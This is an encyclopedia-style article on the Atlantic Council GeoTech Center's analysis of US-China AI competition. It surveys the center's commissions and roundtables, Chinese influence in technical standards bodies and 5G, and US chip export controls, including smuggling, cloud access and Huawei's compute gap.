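# The Atlantic Council GeoTech Center on US-China competition in AI

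## The center and how its view of China developed, 2020 to 2026

The GeoTech Center is a technology policy program of the Atlantic Council, a nonpartisan think tank in Washington that promotes US leadership abroad in partnership with Europe. It opened in March 2020 and studies how new technologies and data affect politics between states. Much of its work concerns China. The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and they compete over the chips that AI runs on, the technical rules that products everywhere have to follow, and which side's systems other countries will buy. The center's first authors looked for ways the two rivals could write rules for AI together, but by 2026 the center was advising Washington on how to stay ahead with help from allies.

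David Bray was the center's founding director. The Atlantic Council listed the consulting firm Accenture, the security-ink maker SICPA and the Rockefeller Foundation among the center's founding partners. Lloyd Whitman, a former White House science official, became senior director in June 2022 (Atlantic Council 2022), and Raul Brens Jr., a former diplomat, later took charge. The center is one of the Council's five Technology Programs, along with the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, the Democracy + Tech Initiative and the Capacity Building Initiative. Graham Brookie, a vice president of the Council, oversees all five, according to his DFRLab profile, *Graham Brookie*. Several of these programs also publish on China, so a Council paper about Chinese technology is often not the center's.

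The center holds roundtables, interviews experts and runs commissions. On the commissions, members of Congress serve as honorary co-chairs, company executives and former officials deliberate, and Council staff do much of the writing. These methods help the center learn what well-placed people think and can agree on, but they are much less suited to finding out whether a policy works, even when a commission reports consensus.

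### The Rockefeller roundtables

The center's first large project on China began in mid-2019, before the center existed, when the Rockefeller Foundation gave a grant to another Council program, the Foresight, Strategy, and Risks Initiative. The grant was for a study of China as a "global citizen" and of its use of AI as a development tool. Mathew Burrows, who directed that initiative, wrote up the results with Julian Mueller-Kaler, a fellow at the new center. The team held meetings in Paris, Brussels, Berlin, Beijing and Shanghai, and then online with participants in India and Africa. According to the Atlantic Council's *Smart Partnerships Series*, officials had dominated the earlier meetings, while Berlin drew mostly businesspeople. The Indian sessions dealt with health and with relations between India and China, and the African session dealt with development.

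The Paris meeting, on September 16 and 17, 2019, brought together about 60 people from the United States, China and Europe during the US-China trade war. According to *Tech Cooperation at a Precarious Junction* (Burrows and Mueller-Kaler 2020), US officials opened the discussion by saying that the United States would not cooperate with China on AI as long as China remained undemocratic and used the technology to extend surveillance. The Chinese delegation objected strongly and pointed to America's "imperfect record on human rights". Scientists, academics and businesspeople from all three sides asked for more cooperation. The Europeans were most alarmed when the US officials urged European democracies to stay away from China on technology. *Smart partnerships amid great power competition* (Burrows and Mueller-Kaler 2021) reports that this left them "not just in disbelief but in fear" of a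 rivalry that could spiral out of control.

French participants, many of them veterans of climate negotiations, proposed instead that experts from all countries first agree on an account of AI's harms and benefits, much as scientists had done for the climate. The G20, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and regional bodies could then use that account to coordinate social, economic and ethical protections. The comparison was pointed because the Trump administration had decided to leave the Paris climate agreement.

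*Smart partnerships*, which appeared in January 2021, is the fullest statement of the center's early view. Burrows and Mueller-Kaler (2021) make its case for regulatory cooperation despite rivalry in a companion chapter, *Cooperation in a bipolar world*. They argue that each power fears rules at home will make it fall behind in the AI race. If the same rules bind everyone, that fear weakens, and governments can deal with lost jobs, surveillance and other harms that none of them handles well alone. Burrows and Mueller-Kaler wanted governments and companies to start at home by being open about their failures with AI as well as their successes, because a public that distrusts the technology will not back an international agreement about it.

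The roundtables gave mixed support to this argument. Europeans wanted binding rules, while the Chinese and American participants cared more about a level playing field. Chinese officials were open to regulatory frameworks, but many Western participants worried that rules would stifle innovation. However, officials risk little by expressing openness at a roundtable, and rules that bind two rival powers need a way to check that both comply.

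Burrows and Mueller-Kaler thought agreement on common AI rules unlikely, and they laid much of the blame on Washington. In their summary of the Paris meeting, they wrote that the US government would accept losses on both sides as long as China lost more. They also took the Chinese grievance seriously, citing a Chinese expert in Berlin who explained that people in Beijing speak of their country's "restoration", never its "rise". Participants warned of a new Cold War over technology, and Burrows and Mueller-Kaler added that collaboration becomes much harder once leaders treat technology mainly as a matter of national security. Some people in Chinese policy circles reportedly welcomed decoupling, the separation of the two economies, because it showed Beijing which domestic weaknesses it had to repair, an observation that has held up well.

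The report ends with three scenarios. Burrows and Mueller-Kaler call *An unequal world* (2021) probably the base case. In it, technology widens the gaps within and between countries, and the United States and China race but still cooperate a little because trouble at home gives both a reason to. The European Union sets many of the norms, and the G20 develops benchmarks for AI safety. In their *A bipolar world* (2021), Washington threatens to stop sharing intelligence with countries that buy Chinese 5G equipment and to sanction foreign technology firms. Southeast Asia leans toward Beijing, AI development turns military, and a Biden administration continues decoupling. *A multilateral resurgence* (2021) is the hopeful scenario, in which the United States and China negotiate over autonomous weapons as Washington once did with the Soviets, and countries adopt international frameworks for AI.

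But that last world, the only one in which the two powers agree on real rules for AI, comes about only after a confrontation on the scale of the Cuban Missile Crisis. This is a serious problem for the report as policy advice, because nobody would choose to go through such a crisis and the report presents no safer route to such an agreement as likely.

### The 2021 Commission and the "GeoTech Decade"

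Bray had begun to shift his emphasis to coalition-building before *Smart partnerships* came out. In a December 2020 notice, the Atlantic Council quoted him saying that American success would depend on assembling a coalition of "digital democracies and more". The center's first commission, on the Geopolitical Impacts of New Technologies and Data (the 2021 Commission), took the same position in its May 2021 report. Its chairs were two executives, John Goodman of Accenture Federal Services and Teresa Carlson of the software company Splunk. Two senators and two representatives, split evenly between the parties, were honorary co-chairs.

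The Atlantic Council's *Report of the Commission on the Geopolitical Impacts of New Technologies* (2021) divides recent history into ten-year blocks: counterterrorism from 2001, falling trust in governments and big technology companies from 2011, and from 2021 a "GeoTech Decade", in which technology and data would strongly affect how states compete and cooperate. As history this is thin. Its use was to tell Congress that a dozen separate subjects, from vaccines to satellites, belonged to one strategy. The aim of that strategy was for "the United States and its allies" to remain preeminent in key technologies. The commissioners pointed out that US government spending on research and development had grown by 4.3 percent a year between 2000 and 2017, against 17.3 percent in China. (A country that starts from a low base will always look good on growth rates.)

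They asked the administration to write a National and Economic Security Technology Strategy with a long-term technical goal for each field. For AI, the goal was algorithms that people could test and trust, that could handle sparse or corrupted data, and that needed far less data, power and time. They also recommended a framework for assessing AI's ethical and social effects, and a more active US role in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a group of governments and experts.

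The advice on supply chains covered software as well as physical goods because attackers had recently hidden malicious code in an update from the company SolarWinds, which as many as 18,000 of its customers had downloaded. The commissioners wanted federal oversight of all critical resources, regular joint assessments with allies, a strategy to deter attacks on critical digital resources, and public investment in a secure supply of chips.

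For secure communications they proposed continuous monitoring of the software and hardware that federal agencies use, and then looked further ahead to quantum information science, which uses the behavior of very small particles to compute and communicate. A strong enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, and China had made the field a priority in its five-year plan. The commissioners therefore wanted the United States to agree on shared technical milestones with its allies, to lead in writing the international standards for quantum security, and to answer Chinese efforts to influence such standards. (The center published a whole study of technical standards that October.)

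The report's main proposal for working with like-minded countries was a new multilateral mechanism through which democracies would coordinate technology policy, standards and development and share research results. Its "Global GeoTech Alliance" was a separate proposal for an advisory council of US officials and US companies. Cooperation would be difficult even with friendly countries, partly because of the expense. Countries outside the EU that join Horizon Europe, the EU's research program, pay in proportion to the size of their economies, and the commissioners calculated that the American share would have been $131.4 billion.

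Under the proposal most relevant to China, which does not name the country, the administration would review every year how other countries use technology, focusing on privacy, civil liberties and human rights, and would favor cooperation with those that behaved well. The commissioners' position was softer than what US officials had said in Paris, because they acknowledged that some advances, such as a better test for a disease, might benefit every nation. But it still made cooperation depend on how a government treats its own citizens. Only four months separate this report from *Smart partnerships*, and on the question that had divided the Paris meeting, it is closer to the American position than to the French one.

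### The 2026 Commission

Frederick Kempe, the Council's president, announced the next commission in an Atlantic Council column, *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*. He called the contest with China the most consequential technology race since the start of the nuclear age, and wrote that its outcome would decide whether authoritarian or democratic values set global norms. The Commission on AI (the 2026 Commission) worked from October 2025 to June 2026 on six areas: innovation, talent, governance, supply chains, energy, and allies and partners. Staff from across the Council wrote the commission's report, *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026).

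Its most useful finding is that adoption matters as much as invention. Brookie and Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who wrote the chapter on overall findings, argue that a country that focuses only on building the most powerful model can succeed and still fall behind, because the economic and military gains come from using AI. They are implicitly comparing such a country with China. DeBlanc-Knowles had told Kempe that Beijing's "AI-plus" policy gives it an advantage in steering AI into every sector of the economy.

 

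Public attitudes are also part of the argument, because people who distrust a technology adopt it slowly. Brookie and deBlanc-Knowles cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which 38 percent of Americans said they were excited about AI products, compared with 79 to 84 percent of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand. DeBlanc-Knowles and Ryan Pan also write in the report that Chinese open-source models rose from 1.2 percent of global AI use at the end of 2024 to 30 percent over 2025, but their data cover only OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

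The Commission's main practical proposal is a national AI scorecard. The chapter's five authors say that policymakers spend too much time on models' benchmark scores, that the other data they need are scattered across agencies, and that nobody separates early warnings from late results. A lengthening queue for grid connections is an early warning, while productivity gains and public backlash show up late. The scorecard would group such indicators under seven headings, the six areas plus public trust, and allies could later keep similar ones. The idea is sensible, but most of the existing sources they name, such as Census surveys and federal agencies' lists of their own AI uses, cover only the United States. These sources would show whether the country is improving much more readily than whether it is ahead of China.

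The title of the 2026 report makes US leadership the aim, whereas the 2021 Commission wrote of preeminence for the United States and its allies together. The difference is more one of emphasis than of doctrine, since both commissions wanted the United States to lead alongside its allies. The larger change since *Smart partnerships* is in the view of China. In the closing chapter, Brookie, Matt Petit and Pan write that China ultimately seeks to remake the international system "in its own image". Their section on managing the competition recommends a better American message to other countries, steady work in standards bodies and renewed alliances, and proposes no negotiations with Beijing.

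In the report's chapter on allies, Mark Scott and Pan cite the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons as a model of the common purpose that Washington should now build to counter Chinese influence. But the United States drew up that treaty with the Soviet Union, its chief rival, so it is a better precedent for the case for negotiation that Burrows and Mueller-Kaler made in 2021.

All of this work treats allies as necessary but hard to keep. In 2021, Burrows and Mueller-Kaler saw countries pursuing digital sovereignty (control over the data and systems they depend on) to avoid picking a side. In 2026, Scott and Pan found close US partners doing the same, partly because they feared depending on the United States. In response, they propose that the United States and its allies jointly supply an AI stack (the chips, data centers, models and other layers that AI needs).

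### Interests and independence

Thirteen of the 19 commissioners listed in the 2026 report work for technology companies, including NVIDIA, AMD, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Meta and Anthropic. Three more work for the Atlantic Council. None is listed with a university affiliation, whereas the 2021 Commission had two members from universities and several former senior officials. Ron Ash, one of the two co-chairs, is from Accenture Federal Services, which also supplied a co-chair in 2021. Accenture Federal Services and Amazon Web Services supported the 2021 Commission financially, according to a press release (Atlantic Council, 2021), and both companies had people on it.

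These firms have a large financial stake in the advice. The 2026 Commission recommends more federal money for research, faster government purchasing of AI, easier permits for energy projects, and attachés in US missions abroad to promote exports of American and allied AI. Companies that sell chips, cloud computing and models would gain from all of these. The finding about adoption is sound, but it also implies that more people should use what the commissioners' employers sell. The advice may still be right, and a panel without industry members would have known less about supply chains. But agreement among the commissioners is weak evidence for proposals that benefit their employers, and stronger evidence for proposals that would cost their employers money, as export controls would cost the chip makers.

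In reply, the Council relies on its Intellectual Independence Policy, which requires every donor to agree that the Council keeps control of the content and conclusions of its work. The 2026 report adds that readers should not attribute its findings to any individual commissioner or institution, and the Commission's web page, the Atlantic Council's *The GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar statement about endorsement. The policy addresses the suspicion that donors dictate the text, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about who gets a seat, since a panel's membership can shape its questions and its sense of what is reasonable without anyone giving an order. The rule against attribution lets executives speak freely, but it also keeps readers from learning which company argued for which recommendation.

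## Technical standards and 5G

Technical standards are agreed rules that let products from different makers work together, such as those that let a traveler's phone connect to a foreign network. Governments care about standards because they tend to favor whoever wrote them, and many officials in Washington came to fear that China would write the standards for the next generation of technology. In *Standardizing the Future*, Neaher, Bray and colleagues (2021) examined that fear for the GeoTech Center by counting who holds the votes in standards organizations. They found "no cause for concern", at least for the time being.

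### How a standard is made

Standards bodies, the organizations that agree on these rules, differ in who belongs to them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, have countries as members. Other bodies admit companies, and 15 of the 39 in the center's study sort members into tiers by how much they pay and give the top tier full voting rights.

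Barrett (2024), in *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*, describes how ISO develops standards. Each country's national committee sends experts, many of them employees of private companies, to working groups that draft the text. The working groups belong to technical committees, and one country runs each committee's secretariat. The national committees then vote on the draft, although the aim throughout is consensus rather than a narrow majority. A company that wants its technology in an ISO standard therefore has to persuade engineers from rival firms and other countries.

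Adopting a technical standard is voluntary, but once the leading firms adopt it or a government writes it into law, a company that ignores it may lose its customers. Companies adopt a standard because it opens a larger market to them, and Neaher and colleagues add that those who took part in the negotiation nearly always follow the outcome, even if they wanted a different one.

A company profits greatly when a standard requires a technique it has patented. Every manufacturer that follows the standard needs a license, so the company earns money even on its competitors' products. Engineers also tend to build later technologies on existing standards, which prolongs the advantage. Neaher and colleagues quote a saying from China's standards agency that "First-class companies do standards", while second-tier companies do technology and third-tier companies do products.

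China joined this system only in the late 1990s, and many people there believe that the West wrote the early rules for digital technology while China was too weak to object. The China Standards 2035 plan is meant to prevent a repeat of this. According to Neaher and colleagues, its core aims are to increase the number of international standards owned by Chinese organizations and to place more Chinese representatives in senior posts at the main standards bodies. AI is a priority, and a 2018 Chinese white paper dealt only with AI standards.

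Writers date China's standards plan anywhere from 2018 to 2021. Barrett's chronology, the clearest, places a "Standards 2035" project in 2018 and a national strategy in 2021. The strategy's best-known target is to bring 85 percent of China's domestic standards into line with international ones. Barrett points out that this is ambiguous: China could reach it by getting its own standards accepted abroad or by adopting foreign ones at home. Only the first should worry Washington much.

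### Counting the votes

Neaher and colleagues looked at 39 standards bodies and nine countries: the United States, China, Germany, Japan, France, Italy, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Canada. They counted each country's full voting members as of July 2021 in the part of each body that gives final approval to standards. As a proxy for nationality, they used headquarters location for member companies and place of residence for individual members. For a few large bodies, they also recorded who led the drafting committees. They supplemented the count with interviews.

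The United States held at least half of the votes in 11 of the 39 bodies. None of the other eight countries, China included, reached half in any. China usually had about as large a share as France or Japan, and if any country had more than its economy would justify, it was Germany. Some of the individual figures look quite different from one another:

| Body | Votes or posts counted | United States | China |
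|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE Standards Association (electrical engineering) | Board members | 67% | 17% |
| Internet Engineering Task Force | Working group chairs | 56% | 3% |
| Car Connectivity Consortium | Full voting members | 17% | 19% |
| 3GPP (mobile networks) | Full voting members | 13% | 19% |
| ITU | Votes of member states | 1% | 1% |
| ITU-T (the ITU's standards arm) | Study group rapporteurs | 4% | 28% |

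The last row covers rapporteurs, who each lead the work on a particular technical question and so guide the drafting. It gives a very different impression from the row above, though both describe the same organization. Every country has one vote in the ITU, so the vote shares of the United States and China there are almost useless as a measure of their influence, which depends on how many other governments' support each can win. Neaher and colleagues recognize this when they write that China relies in the ITU on support from the countries that gain most from Chinese investment. Yet the ITU and its three branches supply four of the 39 entries in the count.

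The other entries also differ in importance. The count gives the CompactFlash Association, which maintains a memory card standard, the same weight as 3GPP, which writes the specifications for 5G. It also includes regional organizations such as ATIS, a North American telecommunications group in which the United States unsurprisingly had 91 percent of the votes. Neaher and colleagues sensibly warn readers not to compare bodies whose members are countries with bodies whose members are companies, but their headline figure of 11 out of 39 combines all the types.

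Barrett explains that an American company with offices in London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney can pay for its employees to serve as experts for several countries at once. Counts by country, like Barrett's own for ISO, therefore miss some corporate influence. The center's method counts the company under the country where it is headquartered, but assumes that it represents that country's government. This assumption is doubtful for an American firm and somewhat better for a Chinese firm.

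### Would packing the committees work?

Neaher and colleagues also argue that China would be wasting its money even if it filled the committees with loyal delegates, because engineers and buyers prefer standards that work well and cost little. Their example is SECAM, a color television system that a French company developed in the late 1950s. The French government promoted it for years to help the country's television manufacturers, mainly by encouraging former colonies to adopt it. But most European countries chose PAL, a West German system that was easier to edit, and some that had started with SECAM switched later.

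This is weaker evidence than they take it to be. France pressured other governments but did not, in their account, pack any committee, so the story shows that a political campaign can fail to sell an inferior product. A better product that appeared at about the same time also contributed to the failure. Their own description of the QWERTY keyboard supports the opposite conclusion. That layout has survived since 1874 because replacing the machines and retraining the typists would cost too much, so a standard adopted early can evidently last a very long time without being the best.

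*Forging the 5G future* (Luong, 2024), a study from the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, better supports the center's view. It reports that Chinese participants often submit dozens of low-quality proposals to ITU-T committees because their government pays a subsidy for each one. Experienced engineers among the other participants can presumably recognize these proposals as low quality.

Newer figures also suggest that China has become much more active in standards bodies but does not dominate them. Barrett found that China's leadership posts at ISO rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023, the third-largest total, and that by 2024 it took part in more ISO committees than any major Western country. But members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, still held 84 percent of the leadership posts in 2023. At the International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO's sister organization, China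 ran 15 committee secretariats in 2024, compared with 38 for Germany and 27 for the United States. Barrett concludes that China's rise mostly reflects its growing economy and research output, and that any capture of these organizations "is yet to become apparent", though it could happen later. These figures leave out 3GPP and the ITU, where China was furthest ahead in the center's own count.

Shortly before the second Trump administration took office, Agarwal made the opposing case in *The Silent Struggle*, a paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. He argues that Chinese standards could spread state control and surveillance, make other countries dependent on Chinese suppliers and enable espionage. His main evidence is 5G, and he credits Chinese influence over the 5G standards with helping Huawei and ZTE, China's two big makers of telecommunications equipment,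 to dominate the world market. He adds that in September 2024 the ITU approved three standards for 6G, the next generation, that a Chinese academy and a Chinese telecommunications company had developed.

Saunders and Neaher (2022) had already written in *Beyond CHIPS* that China Standards 2035 had not destabilized the standards system as some had feared. They were at least as worried about a European Union plan to limit foreign participation in writing European standards. Agarwal's examples do not quite refute them. ITU approval does not oblige anyone to use a 6G standard, and Luong attributes much of Huawei's success to cheap state loans and low prices. But Saunders and Neaher's assessment covered standards bodies in general, and a country can have an ordinary share of 39 organizations while being very strong in the one or two that matter most to its industry.

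### 5G and Huawei

The most important standards body here is 3GPP, because mobile operators around the world build their networks to its specifications. By the center's own test, 19 percent of the members is not a disproportionate share for China, the world's second-largest economy. But a member count leaves out most of what gives a company influence in a standards body, above all its patents and technical contributions.

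Luong cites one 2019 estimate that Chinese firms owned 36 percent of the patents that a 5G product cannot avoid using, compared with 14 percent for American firms. Luong also reports that Huawei had sent 3,098 engineers to meetings on 5G standards and filed 19,473 technical contributions. These figures were public before the center published its study, and including them would have made its picture of 3GPP less reassuring. They are biased, though, because Chinese subsidies reward the number of patents and proposals, and the number of contributions filed is little indication of how many ended up in the standard.

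The center's advice that the United States should win by making better products is also hard to apply to 5G. American firms hold valuable 5G patents and make many of the chips, but Luong notes that none makes the radio equipment that connects phones to the network, so American operators buy it from foreign suppliers such as Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung.

*Standardizing the Future* does not mention Huawei, and the Council's detailed work on the company and on network security came from other programs. In March 2020 the Scowcroft Center published the earlier of the two main texts, *A framework for an open, trusted, and resilient 5G global telecommunications network* (Watts 2020). Watts calculated that Chinese suppliers offered discounts of about 25 percent on networks that could cost $10 billion to $100 billion or more. He thought the usual debate about flaws in the equipment was secondary to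 the danger that the suppliers have to obey Chinese law and that large numbers of Chinese technicians would probably maintain the networks for years. He wanted democracies to offer cheap export loans and to support open radio networks, in which an operator can combine parts from several makers instead of depending on one giant supplier.

Luong focuses more on the equipment itself. She cites reports that Vodafone found hidden backdoors in Huawei products, and that Huawei was in a position to eavesdrop on 6.5 million customers of the Dutch operator KPN, though this does not prove that it did. But a government choosing a supplier for the next 20 years has to consider what that supplier could do, because replacing a compromised one can mean rebuilding nearly the whole network. Luong recommends that Washington fully fund its program to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks and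 share what it knows about the risks with other countries.

Vote shares are a poor measure of influence at the ITU, and her study also shows how a country can build support there without having more votes than others. Houlin Zhao, a Chinese official, led the agency from 2015 to 2022, while Huawei submitted more than 2,000 proposals to its study groups. The United States then campaigned successfully for an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to succeed him. At an ITU conference in 2023, Chinese officials held more than 50 bilateral meetings to win support for using a band of radio frequencies around 6 gigahertz for mobile networks. If most countries follow China, manufacturers will sell equipment for that band more cheaply, but the United States will not share in the savings because it has given the band mainly to Wi-Fi.

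The supply chain chapter of the Atlantic Council's 2026 report compares the question of whose AI models the world's applications run on with the older worry about whose telecommunications equipment carries its phone calls.

### The advice and who was behind it

Neaher and colleagues described three ways the United States could respond to China's rise. It could accept China as an equal and seek a balance of interests, which would mean tolerating more Chinese influence over how states govern the internet. It could work with allies to offer China a bargain, in which Beijing would gain a respected place in international bodies if it followed their rules, and foreign companies would get more say in China's own standards. Or it could try to shut China out. They expected this last approach to fail because European countries would be reluctant to join, and they thought it would split the world into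 two blocs with incompatible technology.

Their recommendations were milder than any of these scenarios. They advised Washington to invest in American technology, to set up an office to handle relations between government and industry on standards, and to send the same people to meetings consistently rather than send more people. They also passed on suggestions for publicly funding groups that write open-source standards and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States at ISO. These ideas are reasonable, but some would have benefited the interviewees. Of the nine interviewees credited with the suggestions, three worked for the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and one was a former ANSI vice president. Similarly, much of the testimony that standards bodies can resist political pressure came from their own members. Interviewees with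 law enforcement backgrounds were more suspicious and warned that seemingly independent companies might act for the Chinese government.

The center published the study with the American Edge Project, which describes itself as a coalition supporting American innovators. Most of the group's early money came from Facebook. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Investigation* reports that the group's tax filing showed a single $4 million donation between December 2019 and October 2020, and that Facebook had confirmed in May 2020 that it was a contributor. Pixel Envy's *Reporting Live From This Glass House* recounts that Facebook later called its money a "seed grant" and told the Washington Post that the group now had many more supporters. But the next filing, which mostly covered 2021, showed another $34 million from an anonymous donor. According to The Daily Upside's *Meta Bankrolled Influential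 Anti-Antitrust Lobbying Group*, a source told CNBC that this donor was also Facebook.

The center did not state in the study or its press release whether American Edge paid for the work, and the Council's independence policy leaves the conclusions to the authors. American Edge campaigned against antitrust laws and, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*, later warned that China would overtake the United States if Congress regulated AI. The study's main finding, that there was little to fear from China in standards bodies, does not help that message, so in the press release from the Atlantic Council (2021), Frances Townsend, who chaired American Edge's security board, stressed "an increasingly aggressive Chinese Communist Party". The recommendation that Washington support American technology companies suited Facebook much better, and it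 deserves somewhat less trust than the finding.

The center's later advice gives the government a larger role. In August 2022, Saunders and Neaher welcomed a section of the new CHIPS and Science Act that put the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in charge of coordinating federal work on standards for critical technologies. (Saunders was a vice president of ANSI as well as a fellow of the center.) They asked for more training and better coordination, and suggested that federal experts do more of the early work on a new technology, while companies are still inventing it. They also warned that the act only authorized the money and that Congress still had to provide it. According to the 2026 report, funding for NIST and other science agencies has fallen well short of what the act allowed.

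In that report, Scott and Pan say the United States should take NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative to ISO and other international organizations. Under the initiative, industry leads the writing of standards and open protocols for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Scott and Pan call for "a strong US presence" in the process, consistent with the closing chapter's advice on standards bodies.

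In practice, this differs less than it seems to from the 2021 advice to stop worrying about presence and build better technology. The 2021 study also recommended steady participation, and the 2026 report does not propose flooding the committees. The larger change is in purpose, since the center trusted standards bodies to protect themselves in 2021 but now presents them as places where the United States and its allies must counter China. The earlier scenario with allies also offered Beijing something in return for following the rules, which the new advice does not.

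Barrett's figures lend some support to the call for more engagement, showing that American leadership posts at ISO began to fall around 2015 and that American participation also slipped. But the United States has one vote among ISO's roughly 170 members, so a strong presence depends on good engineers who attend for years and employers willing to pay for their time. Export controls had complicated this work, and Agarwal notes that the Commerce Department did not make clear until July 2024 that American companies could take part in international standards work without violating the controls.

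## Semiconductors and export controls

Export controls are government rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a license for them. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can devote to AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules. It has widened them "in fits and starts", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the newest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

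Training a large AI model takes thousands of advanced chips working together, and serving it to millions of users takes many more. Export controls therefore restrict sales of these chips to China. They also restrict chipmaking machines and the specialists who support them, to make it harder for Chinese factories to produce their own chips. The limits on machines matter most in the long run, because a country that can mass-produce advanced chips doesn't need to import them.

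### The Commission's verdict

In the supply chain chapter of the Atlantic Council's 2026 report, Sara Ann Brackett concludes that US export controls have "slowed, but not handicapped" China's AI ambitions. She writes that their effect depends on how well the United States enforces them, how quickly Chinese companies develop substitutes, and whether allies adopt parallel restrictions. She cites smuggling and the growth of the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot as evidence of the controls' limits.

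Brackett does not estimate the size of the slowdown, so the verdict is hard to test. The Chinese developers may have succeeded because advanced chips matter less than Washington assumed, in which case the controls cost American companies sales for little benefit. But if they succeeded because they got the chips anyway, Washington should close the gaps in the controls.

Much of the evidence from late 2026 suggests that Chinese companies got the restricted chips. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that they kept close to the American frontier by using smuggled NVIDIA chips, renting NVIDIA chips in data centers just outside China, and training their own models on the outputs of American ones. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips, which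 the company is not allowed to sell to China. Some of that training may have happened in data centers outside China.

The controls on physical exports left a very large gap because they did not cover remote access, as Representative Michael Lawler complained to Congress. Chinese companies could rent foreign computing power through the cloud without smuggling anything. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, puts the computing power that China could reach this way in 2026 at the equivalent of 1 million H100s, with 2.8 million expected by the end of 2027. The H100 is an older NVIDIA chip that analysts use as a common unit. In the passage on the controls, Brackett mentions smuggling but not renting, which is a serious omission in an assessment of how well they work.

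### Enforcement, the H200 and the new rule

In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspected of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. NVIDIA stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still complaining that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, a problem that more inspectors would not solve.

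The administration was also relaxing the controls. Trump had agreed to let NVIDIA sell China the H200, a more powerful version of the H100, and the government approved licensed exports in early 2026. The chips had to pass through the United States so that Washington could collect a 25 percent tariff. Brackett describes the conditions as an attempt to balance national security with commercial interests. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

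Few chips arrived at first. In July, Kessler told Congress of "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Much of the delay was on the Chinese side. In August, James reported that Beijing had let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Each company's American license reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

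NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). By then China had refused most H200 deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware.

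The current rule took effect on November 19, five months after the Commission finished. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among linked sites, because the rule applies to the sites' combined capacity. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there.

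Morrison Foerster's lawyers add that the rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan from January 2025 to license advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that plan, and companies had been unsure since then which parts still applied. The new rule is open for public comment until January 19, 2027, so its details may change.

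It does much less about chipmaking machines, where Washington needs other governments' help. Bills in the Senate would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers, which suggests that their rules are still weaker. The 2026 Commission would rather coordinate controls with allies than force them to comply.

### China's own chips

Chinese substitutes are improving but remain scarce. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units on satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate the electricity available for computing. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings, assuming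 four months between sale and use. They put the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center regions and found just two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. China has enough electricity but lacks good chips. It added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, against 55 in the United States, according to the Atlantic Council's report. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which fills most of Horinger, has about three-quarters of the performance of an NVIDIA H100, while NVIDIA's newer B200 and B300 have about two and a half times the H100's performance.

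In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, also for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply performance per chip by the number of chips and find that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as NVIDIA. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls limit the main ways it could expand. The word "slowed" seems too weak for a gap this size.

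Huawei's chips are still good enough for some important work. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips. Inference, the work of answering users' requests, is easier to adapt to a particular chip than training. 千龙网's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article on a Beijing news site, gives DeepSeek's figures from live traffic: with inputs averaging 98,400 tokens (pieces of words), the system typically began to answer in 277 milliseconds and then produced about 138 tokens a second.

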